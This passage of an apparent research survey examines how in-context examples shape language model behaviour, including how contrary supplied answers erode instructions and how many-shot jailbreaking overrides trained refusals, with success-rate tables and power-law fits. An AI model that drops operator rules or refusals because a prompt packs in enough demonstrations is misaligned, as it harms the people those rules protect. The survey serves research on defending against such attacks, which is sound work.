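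They backed this up by training small models on artificial documents. In-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, but only when the documents had a consistent hidden theme. This is good evidence that the training data matter more than any particular mechanism. But larger models learned better from examples even when their pre-training loss was no lower, which a theory about the data alone can't explain.

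### Evidence and prior in one equation

A newer study connects the Bayesian explanation with direct changes to a model's internal activity. In activation steering, researchers record that activity on two contrasting sets of prompts, take the difference between the averages, and add some multiple of it while the model runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes the prior odds of a behaviour, while examples add evidence for it:

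log odds = *b* + *a*·*m* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *b* is the logarithm of the prior odds, *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is its effect per unit. *N* is the number of examples, *γ* sets how much they count and *α* sets how quickly their value diminishes. In the table, the independent column has *α* = 0 and the other has *α* = ½. If steering raised the prior odds from 1 in 999 to 1 in 99, then with *α* = ½ it would take 11 examples to reach even odds, instead of 25.

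The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would make a given statement, after showing it up to 128 answers that fit a particular personality. They fitted the equation at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. The predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. They also predicted how many examples it would take for the new personality to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97. The results were similar with flipped sentiment labels.

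This is a strong result for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but the equation describes averages better than individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues built diminishing returns into it because earlier work had observed them, so it doesn't explain why later examples have less effect. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few, and had no clear effect on some other models, such as Phi-4-mini. The researchers tested only two-way choices between a behaviour and its opposite, and their main comparisons used models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

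### A vector for the task

In 2023, two groups found signs that a model can infer a task from examples and store the result. Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, and Hendel and colleagues each extracted a vector from a model that had just read examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. When they added the vector to the model's computation on a prompt with no examples, the model still did the task.

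To find the heads responsible, researchers average each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the model less accurate, and replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. If the correct answer becomes much more likely, that head carries information about the task. Todd and colleagues found that the most influential heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. Some, but not all, of these were induction heads.

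Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights to see which does more. The top 2% of heads by each measure had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so switching off induction heads could also remove some of the task information.

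The researchers therefore switched off induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, this reduced accuracy with ten examples about as little as switching off random heads. Switching off function-vector heads while sparing induction heads reduced accuracy much more, and the difference grew with model size. Olsson and colleagues had used the same name for a different ability, which they measured as the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens. Induction heads mattered more for that ability in all but the smallest models.

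This comparison somewhat favors the function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose the induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. They tested the heads on different tasks from the ones used to choose them, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it, since the tasks were of the same type. Even so, the experiment makes it hard to argue that plain copying drives few-shot learning in larger models.

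Copying may still come first in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but they saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They suggest that the simpler induction heads help the model learn the more complex mechanism. Induction heads take longer to emerge when the training texts are longer, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025).

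### Adding one to everything

Off-by-one addition shows the two mechanisms working together. The prompt gives examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", then asks for 3+3, and a model that follows the pattern answers 7. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. All six learned the pattern to some extent and improved with more examples, and the two best were almost perfect with eight. The answer that fit the pattern never appeared among the example answers, so the models couldn't have copied it.

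Ye and colleagues then traced the computation in Gemma-2 9B and think it works as follows. At "1+1=", the early layers prepare the normal answer, 2, but the next token is 3. Previous-token heads record the discrepancy at the position of the 3. When the model reaches "3+3=", later heads retrieve this information from the examples and add "one more than usual" to the answer in progress. This arrangement, which they call function induction, closely resembles an induction head and its previous-token head, except that the later heads copy an operation instead of a token.

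With 16 examples, Gemma-2 gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. The researchers replaced the output of six function-induction heads with what those heads produce after examples of normal addition. The off-by-one answers fell to 0% and the normal answers rose to 100%. Doing the same to six random heads made almost no difference. Different function-induction heads did different parts of the operation. One raised the score of the number one above the normal answer, another lowered the score of the normal answer, and another lowered the score of the number one below it.

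The same heads contributed when the examples shifted the letters of multiple-choice answers or moved each letter two places along the alphabet. They also helped with addition in base 8, where only some sums need a correction. Gemma-2 still omitted the correction or made only part of it in more than 80% of the sums that needed one. As expected, the conditional rule was harder to pick up than one that always applies.

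The model returned to normal addition as soon as the six heads stopped contributing, so the examples had added something to the usual computation without replacing it. But the tasks all involve some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues say that their account of the circuit is incomplete. The six heads may have no role in choosing a language or overriding a refusal.

Function vectors also don't explain how a model weighs the examples in its prompt. A vector for "answer in French" explains how five examples could affect a sixth answer, but not why five would work when two didn't, or why one bad example among eight does so much damage. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with several examples and scaled them to the same length as vectors from a single question. The vectors from several examples had a weaker effect, though one might have expected more examples to give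 a clearer direction.

### Training without changing the weights

The fourth explanation is that examples in a prompt have an effect similar to gradient descent, even though the model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It measures the error on some examples and changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

For a simple kind of attention, this is a matter of algebra. Suppose a model predicts *y* as *w* × *x*, starting with *w* = 0, and takes one training step on the squared error, Σ ½(*y*ᵢ − *wx*ᵢ)². With a step of size *η*, the new weight is *w* = *η* Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the prediction for a new input *x* is:

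*η* Σ *y*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ × *x*)

Linear attention leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value by the product of its key and the current query:

Σ valueᵢ × (keyᵢ × query)

If the value is *ηy*ᵢ, the key is *x*ᵢ and the query is *x*, the two sums are identical. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step size of 0.2, training gives *w* = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 6. Attention gives 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2 from the first example and 0.2 × 4 × 6 = 4.8 from the second, for a total of 6.

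Von Oswald et al. and Akyürek et al. developed this idea in 2022 and 2023. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) summarises their results as showing that transformers "with appropriate architecture" can implement gradient-based learning. With suitable weights, linear attention performs a training step, but this doesn't establish that a language model trained on ordinary text acquires such weights. A full model also has softmax attention, MLPs and dozens of layers, and it outputs words.

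Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, try to extend the argument to full models to explain why harmful examples have more effect in large numbers. They start from earlier work showing that the context's effect on an MLP can be rewritten as a change to the MLP's weights. The rewriting is valid, but the change depends on the question as well as the examples, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of new weights that is used for all questions. The rewriting also doesn't guarantee by itself that the change reduces the model's error on the examples, which is the purpose of a training step.

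Chen and colleagues' second argument has a more basic problem, which is that it assumes what they present as proved. They define the model's internal state after reading the examples as the state that one small training step on those examples would produce. They then show that, for a small enough step and a smooth enough model, the state shifts in proportion to the step. This is true of small training steps in general, and it doesn't show that reading the examples has the same effect.

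Their formula also averages over the examples. If the examples all push in about the same direction, the average hardly changes as more are added, so the formula doesn't explain why a hundred examples would have more effect than ten. Chen and colleagues did observe that a model's internal state drifts further as harmful examples accumulate, but we would expect the same drift if the Bayesian explanation were right.

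The comparison with training is still worth testing further. If a model made a small update after each example, later updates could partly undo earlier ones, which would give recent examples more influence. An example that the model already predicted well would cause little error and so little change, which would produce diminishing returns. So far, the idea has been proved only for linear attention, and it remains an analogy for the models people use.

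### How to tell the explanations apart

Some of the explanations are compatible. For example, function-vector heads could carry out something close to Bayesian inference. A few experiments have tested cases where the explanations lead to different predictions. In off-by-one addition, the models gave answers that weren't in the prompt, which rules out literal copying as a complete explanation. The results of switching off the two sets of heads favour function vectors over induction heads, at least for few-shot tasks with short answers in models of up to 7 billion weights.

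The order of the examples also offers evidence about how the model continues a pattern. If the model treats the examples as independent evidence, or does the equivalent of a single training step on all of them, rearranging them should change nothing. If it does the equivalent of a sequence of small updates, the latest examples should have more influence. GPT-3 strongly preferred the last label it had seen, which fits a sequence of updates better. But attention heads that give more weight to nearby text could also explain this preference, so distinguishing between the explanations requires a finer test.

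Repeating an example might help show how a model uses the examples in its prompt. Suppose one prompt contains five different questions with French answers and another contains the same question and answer five times. The four extra copies would give an ideal reader very little new evidence. But an induction head would have five matching places to copy from, and repeated training steps on one example would keep having an effect until the model predicted that example well. Comparing the model's answers to many new questions under each prompt would show how much it discounts repeated evidence.

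Researchers could also test the gradient-descent explanation directly. They could fine-tune a copy of the model very slightly on the five French pairs and measure how the probabilities change on hundreds of unrelated questions, then put the same pairs in the original model's prompt and measure again. If reading examples is like training on them, the two sets of changes should match question by question. A general shift towards French in both cases would not distinguish this explanation from the others, which also allow for it.

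The Bayesian explanation also suggests measuring whether examples still change the odds of a forbidden answer when a restriction is in place. An instruction such as "answer in English" might only lower the starting odds of a French answer. Enough French examples would then overcome it, unless their combined evidence levelled off. Alternatively, the instruction or the model's training might make the examples irrelevant to how the assistant should reply. The odds would then stay the same however many examples the prompt contained.

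## When an instruction and the examples disagree, which does the model follow?

Some models drop an instruction after a single contrary example, while others keep following it through dozens. The most direct evidence comes from Camassa and Shiller, who gave models prompts containing a user's instruction and a growing number of supplied assistant turns that ignored it. Each of the 13 models they tested eventually followed the instruction much less often in at least some conditions.

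### One instruction against up to 50 answers

In their design, the user's instruction applies to "each one of my questions in this conversation", and the model writes only the answer to the last question. The English/French case would fit this design, with up to 50 French answers instead of five.

In the language conditions, the model had to translate English questions into Russian or French instead of answering them. In the English/French case, every new question is a small reminder of English, so models might keep using English a little longer.

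The two language conditions were among 16. Five others asked for the same words in response to every question, such as "USA" when every supplied answer was "EU". Six asked for a persona, a programming language or an opinion in each answer, and three came from a follow-up experiment. The 1% to 99% range mentioned earlier applies only to the conditions with fixed words. On tasks such as translation, the averages ranged from 4% to 70%.

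In the table, "half" is the smallest number of supplied turns, out of the twelve tested, at which the model followed the instruction at most 50% of the time.

| Model | Fixed words, average | Half | Tasks, average | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
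| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed words, four models obeyed the instruction half the time or less after one supplied turn, and nine did after three. Camassa and Shiller write that nearly all the models still obeyed at high rates after one turn, which doesn't match their table. Qwen3 235B obeyed an average of 1.2% of the time over the twelve lengths, so it can't have obeyed more than about 14% of the time at any length, even the shortest. Llama 3.3 still obeyed 95% of the time after 50 turns.

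With tasks instead of a fixed word, most models declined more slowly, and their ranking changed. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% after one turn to 50% or less by turn 22. GPT-5.2, which had rarely kept to a fixed word, stayed above 50% through 31 turns of tasks.

Five French answers would fall between two of the tested lengths, four and six turns. Going by the task averages, four of the models had dropped to half or below by four turns, and three more had by six. The other six didn't drop that far until at least eleven. A prompt that makes one model switch to French could easily have little effect on another.

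General ability doesn't explain the ranking well. With fixed words, the averages didn't correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions, or IFBench, which tests instruction following. With tasks, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, which narrowly missed significance. With only 13 models, a correlation has to be about that large to be significant, so the task results are inconclusive.

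Post-training makes some difference. Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 after each of three post-training stages. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model followed task instructions 30% of the time when one earlier turn contradicted them. Direct preference optimisation raised that to 94%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning added nothing. But by the third contrary turn, even the finished model followed the instructions half the time or less.

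### Why a repeated word is harder to resist

Unlike a fixed word, a task requires the model to use the question and produces answers that vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller separated these two features by testing three models on conditions that each had only one. In the first, the model had to read each question and label it with one word, "science" or "humanities", while every supplied answer was "economics". In the second, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about animals while the supplied answers were about geography, or the reverse.

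| Average instruction-following | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed words | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word labels | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Sentences about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

They conclude that varied example answers help models keep following the instruction, and that it hardly matters whether those answers engage with the question. They propose that identical one-word answers are easy for induction heads to copy, while varied text gives function vectors more influence. They also suggest that natural sentences may keep the model closer to its usual assistant persona. They didn't examine the models' internal activity, so both ideas are untested.

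The conclusion also rests on two models, because Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern. It almost always kept to a fixed word but did much worse when it had to write varied sentences. Camassa and Shiller call it a partial exception and say its scores were too close to the maximum to reveal any difference, but it scored only 51% on varied sentences.

Most models should therefore be harder to prime to answer in a particular language than to repeat a word. A series of French answers has the language in common, but the words keep changing.

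### What the instruction asks for

Some models keep following an instruction for longer when it asks for a true or friendly statement. Camassa and Shiller had the user ask for "The earth is round" when the supplied answers were "The earth is flat", and then swapped the two. They did the same with "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful". On average, models followed the true or friendly instruction 12 percentage points more often than the false or hostile one. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, following the true or friendly instruction 87% of the time and the false or hostile one 6% of the time.

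Swapping the statements changes both the instruction and the examples, so obedience isn't the only thing that varies. Opus 4.6 seems to have preferred the true or friendly statement whether the user or the examples called for it. When the opinion about helpfulness was part of a longer answer, Opus 4.6's gap shrank to one point. GPT-5.2's gap was 48 points in that condition, and Kimi K2 followed the hostile instruction 51 points more often than the friendly one. A few models therefore strongly prefer agreeable instructions, but the preference isn't general.

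### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. GPT-5.2's average rose from 17% to 64% with fixed words and from 57% to 92% with tasks. (Another table in the paper lists its fixed-word average without reasoning as 10%, so the exact gain is uncertain.) Hermes-4 70B went from 2% to 68% with fixed words and from 4% to 60% with tasks.

The remaining failures don't all have the same cause. Three of Hermes-4's written reasoning traces illustrate this:

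- The user had asked for translations into Russian, and the prompt contained 43 translations into French. The model went back and forth, decided that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, and translated into French.
- The user had asked for "I hate being helpful", against eight answers of "I love being helpful". The model reasoned that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements, and gave the friendly answer again.
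- The user had asked for "USA", against eight answers of "EU". The model recognised that the earlier answers were wrong and resolved to write "USA" from then on. It then wrote "EU".

In the first two cases, the model drew a doubtful conclusion from the examples. In the third, its conclusion was right but didn't control its answer. Three hand-picked traces can't establish how common each failure is, and written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer.

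Models are also poor at predicting whether they will resist the pattern. Camassa and Shiller asked them, just before the last question, whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting "the pattern" would have been right 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 obeyed the instruction in 93% of trials but predicted that it would in only 14%. Asking for a prediction also changed what some models did. GPT-5.2 obeyed 23 percentage points more often after making a prediction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed 27 points less often.

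### One contrary sentence

A single sentence can undo some instructions, even if it isn't presented as an answer. In the experiment described earlier, Goworek and Dubossarsky told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as another. They then added a sentence containing one of the two words and measured which word the model preferred in an unfinished sentence. Nothing in the prompt linked the added sentence to the instruction.

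| Instruction | Added sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs. | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The letter eats crumbs. | The preference flips from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs. | The preference flips from "letter" back to "mouse" |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs. | The preference for "mouse" weakens |

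In the second row, the added sentence implies the reverse of the substitution the user asked for. In the third, the added sentence only uses "mouse" in the normal way, but the model still went back to the normal word. Without an instruction, the added sentences hardly affected the model's choice. In a check on 56 word pairs, where the substitution was meant to last "for the rest of this conversation", the largest reversals lowered one word's probability by about 40 percentage points and raised the other's by about 50.

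Simple repetition can't explain all of this. If the model just favoured a word it had recently seen, "The mouse eats crumbs" should have made "mouse" more likely in both of the last two rows, but "mouse" became less likely in the fourth row. The model seems, in effect, to have weighed the sentence against the instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky are more cautious and leave open whether the model changed how it understood the words or only which word it tended to produce.

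They tested one mid-sized model, without reasoning. An instruction to swap the meanings of two words is also unusual, and a model may abandon it more readily than an ordinary instruction about language or format. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will keep following a rule once it has started. Later text can change the rule's effect, even if nobody presents that text as an example.

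### When two instructions conflict

Tests of conflicting instructions mostly measure whether a model follows the higher-ranking instruction, rather than how examples affect it. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier against a ranking that put the system prompt first, followed by the user's message, the conversation history and the output of tools. When lower-ranking text contradicted the main instruction, GPT-4o's average score fell to 70, from 92 on the same tasks in a single message. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 92 to 14.

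Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, found much the same with simple conflicts over format, such as English versus French or capitals versus lower case. The six models they tested followed a single such rule 75% to 91% of the time. When the user's message contradicted the system prompt, they followed the system prompt only 10% to 46% of the time on average. In the language conflict, Qwen-7B always followed the user's message.

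Unlike an example, a contradictory instruction explicitly tells the model what somebody wants. Geng and colleagues used single-turn prompts with no demonstrations, so their results don't show how models weigh examples, but they do suggest that many of these restrictions were weak to begin with. If a model drops the operator's rule as soon as the user asks for something else, it may be bad at ranking instructions in general rather than especially prone to following patterns.

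One comparison by Zhang and colleagues isolates the effect of an example. The system prompt contained a formatting rule, and the conversation had one earlier exchange. The models averaged 79.6 when that exchange obeyed the rule and 68.9 when only the assistant's earlier reply broke it. A conflicting instruction in the user's earlier message lowered the average to 59.5, and another in the current message lowered it to 17.7.

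One bad example lowered the score by about 11 points, and a contrary instruction in the latest message lowered it by about 42 more. A direct request affected these older models much more than one example did. Camassa and Shiller's results suggest the comparison would look different with ten or twenty bad examples, but none of these studies tested a long run of examples against a system prompt.

### Agents that repeat their own mistakes

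Contrary examples can also build up without anyone adding them on purpose. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, accumulates a record of its own actions. When a call fails, the software around the model usually adds the call and its error message to the conversation, because developers assume the model will then try something else.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this record instead made each of six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, more likely to write the failed call again. The odds of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Among the failed call and three alternatives, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%.

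Gumaan tested whether the models had misunderstood the error message by replacing it with a neutral acknowledgement that the software had recorded the call. The presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect. Neither more detailed error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a detectable difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Recording the same failure twice made the models even more likely to repeat it, but a third copy added much less than the second.

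The effect varied a lot between models. Three models from the SmolLM2 family would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 27% to 43% of cases, but the other three would have done so in 3% or fewer. The effect was weaker in larger models within a family, and Gumaan didn't test any model near the size companies normally use for agents.

An agent that keeps making the same mistake may be copying its earlier attempts, or it may be reaching the same wrong answer afresh each time. In a further experiment, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 tasks and found that 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. When Gumaan deleted the failed calls from the context, the model had no failures to copy, yet the figure rose to 80%. Deleting a failed call restored the earlier context, and because the software always picked the most probable token, the model made the same call again.

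Coding agents offer a possible example with far more capable models. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A configuration file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment. The odds that it did so fell by about 5.6% with each function it wrote. If that decline were steady, 15 more functions would lower compliance from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 79% (about 4 to 1).

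Much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and it was detectable in only two of the three longer coding tasks. McMillan noticed the trend while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test for it. Adding a second file that contradicted the instruction had no detectable effect.

In the sessions where the agent left the comment out, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, after a few that had it. Each omission may have become an example for the next function, but this can't explain the first one. If the agent was copying its own recent work, it should have kept including the comment. The code already in the project, which presumably had no such comments, may have influenced it more. Or the later functions may have been of a kind that made the comment easier to forget. McMillan's data don't distinguish between these possibilities. A direct test would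 be to insert the missing comments into the agent's earlier functions halfway through a session and see whether it started including them again.

### Is imitation the best explanation?

Each supplied turn in Camassa and Shiller's design adds an example and pushes the instruction further back, so a model could be losing track of the instruction instead of imitating the answers. They didn't include the obvious control, a conversation of the same length in which the supplied answers obey the instruction or have nothing to do with it. Their shortest conversation already had one contrary answer, so they also didn't measure how often each model would have obeyed with none.

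Distance from the instruction is still an unlikely explanation for the steepest drops. OLMo 3.1 kept to a fixed word 85% of the time after one supplied answer and half the time or less after two. One more short question and one-word answer can't make an instruction much harder to find, and Llama 3.3 could evidently still find it after 50 supplied answers. Distance is a much more plausible explanation in a long coding session, where thousands of lines separate the instruction from the current function.

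If the examples are responsible, the model might be copying them or inferring from them what the user wants. Camassa and Shiller ran an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. They told six models in advance that some of the assistant's answers would be ready-made, and that the model should follow the instruction once these stopped. If a model had only misjudged what the user wanted, this warning should have led it to follow the instruction.

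The explanation helped some models a lot. Gemma-3 12B's average on the "USA" instruction rose from 14% to 54%, and Gemma-3 27B's from 8% to 35%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7% to 11%, and Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute the drop to noise, since they ran only 15 trials at each length, but such a large drop across several lengths is hard to explain by chance. The explanation mentioned the unwanted answer, which may have made that answer more likely.

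Misjudging the user therefore explains some of the effect in some models. The rest looks like copying, at least with fixed words. Hermes-4's failure to write "USA" after deciding to do so fits this, as does Gumaan's finding that the failed call mattered far more than the message about it. The results with redefined words fit less well, because a sentence's effect depended on its relation to the instruction. Both processes could plausibly contribute when the pattern is something like answering in French, but Camassa and Shiller tested the explanation only with "USA" and "EU".

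### Is following the examples a mistake?

A model that switches to French may be reading the conversation as a person would, taking the user's lack of complaint as acceptance. After 43 French translations in a row, Hermes-4 concluded that "Russian" had been a mistake, which was questionable reasoning but not absurd.

On the other hand, the instruction explicitly covered every question in the conversation, and the user never withdrew it. The French answers came from the assistant, so they show how it behaved but are only indirect evidence of what the user wanted. A careful human assistant who noticed five answers in the wrong language would probably apologise and switch back, or ask which language to use.

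The number of examples affects which view is more convincing. A user might easily leave one contrary answer uncorrected, so a model that abandons the instruction after one or two is making a mistake. After 50 uncorrected answers, it is more plausible that the user doesn't mind. Even that barely excuses a model that follows the pattern after the user has explained that the earlier answers were written in advance, and it doesn't excuse one that works out the right answer but writes the one that fits the pattern.

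The defence also covers only the user's own instructions. A user can't waive an operator's rule or a trained refusal by staying silent, however many examples the prompt contains.

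## How does the effect on trained refusals grow with the number of examples?

In models from 2023, a few examples hardly affected trained refusals, but a few hundred overrode many of them. The main measurements come from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), which tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) Companies have since replaced all five models, so the success rates are out of date, but later work still builds on how those rates changed with the number of examples.

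### From no effect to a large one

The table shows how often Claude 2.0 answered requests it should have refused, depending on how many examples in the prompt showed an assistant answering such requests.

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
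| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A classifier, itself based on Claude 2.0, identified the refusals. It was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled replies, so rates of 1% or 2% may be due entirely to its errors. The table therefore gives no good evidence of an effect with up to eight examples, but the effect is clear in every category by 64.

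The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, or about 340 per example. GPT-3's context window could have held only five or six examples of that length, too few to show the effect.

After 205 examples, Claude 2.0 still refused between a quarter and three-fifths of these requests. Anil and colleagues write that the method doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256, but "consistently" is too strong for these requests. The word fits two other tests better. In one, the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether they would make statements typical of a malign personality, and after around 128 examples all five gave the demonstrated kind of answer nearly every time. In the other, the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked ordinary questions. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% after 256.

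The same model therefore needed about 8 examples to become rude and more than 100 to answer half of the deceptive requests. The number of examples needed to override a model's training varies with the behavior.

### The power law

To catch changes too small to show up in success rates, Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers they had chosen in advance. It followed a power law:

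−E[log *P*] = *C*·*n*^(−*α*) + *K*

- *P* is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer after *n* examples. E means the average over many questions and answers, so the left side is the average negative log-likelihood.
- *C* is the scale. With one example, *n*^(−*α*) equals 1, so the whole expression equals *C* + *K*.
- *α* is the exponent, which sets how fast the value falls as examples accumulate.
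- *K* is the floor that the value approaches but never reaches. If *K* were 0.7, no number of examples could raise a typical answer's probability above about 50%.

When *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, and *α* is its downward slope. Some invented numbers show how *C* and *α* differ in their effects:

| Examples | *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 16, *α* = 0.5 | *C* = 8, *α* = 0.25 |
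|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |

A value of 8 corresponds to a probability of 0.03%, and a value of 1 to 37%. In the first column, the value falls to 1 after 64 examples. Doubling *C* raises the number of examples needed to 256, and halving *α* raises it to 4,096. In general, reaching a target value *t* takes (*C*/*t*)^(1/*α*) examples. When *α* is 0.5, doubling *C* always multiplies this number by four, while halving *α* squares it. A defence that lowers the exponent is therefore much more effective than one that raises the scale, but Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly raised the scale.

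Raising the scale *C* can still be enough if the context window is small. With *α* at 0.5 and room for 1,000 examples, the value would stay above 1 for any *C* over about 32. But context windows have kept growing.

The scale, *C*, describes the model after one example. Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of how likely the harmful answer is with no examples, but *n*^(−*α*) grows without limit as *n* approaches zero, so the model's behaviour with no examples has to be measured separately. In an appendix they offer a "bounded" power law that avoids the problem, *C*·(1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−*α*) + *K*, where *n*₀ is roughly the number of examples needed before the decline sets in. With no examples, it equals *C* + *K*. It fitted better when *n* was small, though it has an extra number to adjust.

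### Why the average is not a success rate

For the requests in the first table, the average negative log-likelihoods were in the hundreds because Anil and colleagues added up the values for every token in a long answer. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁴. This is the probability of only one wording of the answer, so it can be tiny even though Claude 2.0 answered 14% to 37% of these requests after 64 examples.

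Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, but averaging still causes a discrepancy. Suppose a model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 99% on half of the questions and 1% on the other half. It will give that answer about half the time. But the average negative log-likelihood is 2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 10%, because the 1% questions account for nearly all of the average. The power law can predict how the average will fall as examples are added, but predicting how often a model will comply requires more information.

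### Harmless tasks and larger models

In-context learning on harmless tasks followed power laws too. Anil and colleagues measured it on six sets of questions about trivia, logic and common sense, using the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. They take the similarity as some evidence that the same mechanisms let examples override a refusal. If so, developers may find it hard to block these overrides without weakening the model's ability to learn harmless tasks from examples.

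A shared curve is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since different processes can produce power laws. Anil and colleagues describe one in which an attention head averages one vector per example and the rest of the model acts on the result. The average over *n* random examples is noisy, and the effect of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, which gives a power law with an exponent of 1. But the exponents they measured varied with model size, so this account is incomplete at best.

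Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family generally had larger exponents, so they learned faster from examples and needed fewer to reach the same probability. That is worrying if it holds generally, because the ability to learn from examples, which makes a model useful, would also make it easier to prime. But for an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights, Anil and colleagues fitted a formula in which size changes only the floor and every model has the same exponent. The formula fit two harmless question sets accurately but did not fit the personality questions. Whether size affects the speed of learning may depend on the task and on the formula.

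### A Bayesian alternative

The power law describes the data without explaining them. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, started instead from the idea that a model infers which behaviour the examples come from, and worked out the curve that should follow. With two behaviours, it is:

*P*(answer) = (*ρ*₁*p*₁^(*kn*+1) + *ρ*₂*p*₂^(*kn*+1)) / (*ρ*₁*p*₁^(*kn*) + *ρ*₂*p*₂^(*kn*))

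In the English/French case, behaviour 1 is answering in French and behaviour 2 is answering in English as instructed. Their prior probabilities are *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that each would produce the demonstrated answer. The number *k* sets how much each example counts. The formula averages *p*₁ and *p*₂, giving more weight to *p*₁, the French behaviour, as examples accumulate. It works like the earlier calculation with fourfold evidence per example, except that researchers estimate the numbers from data.

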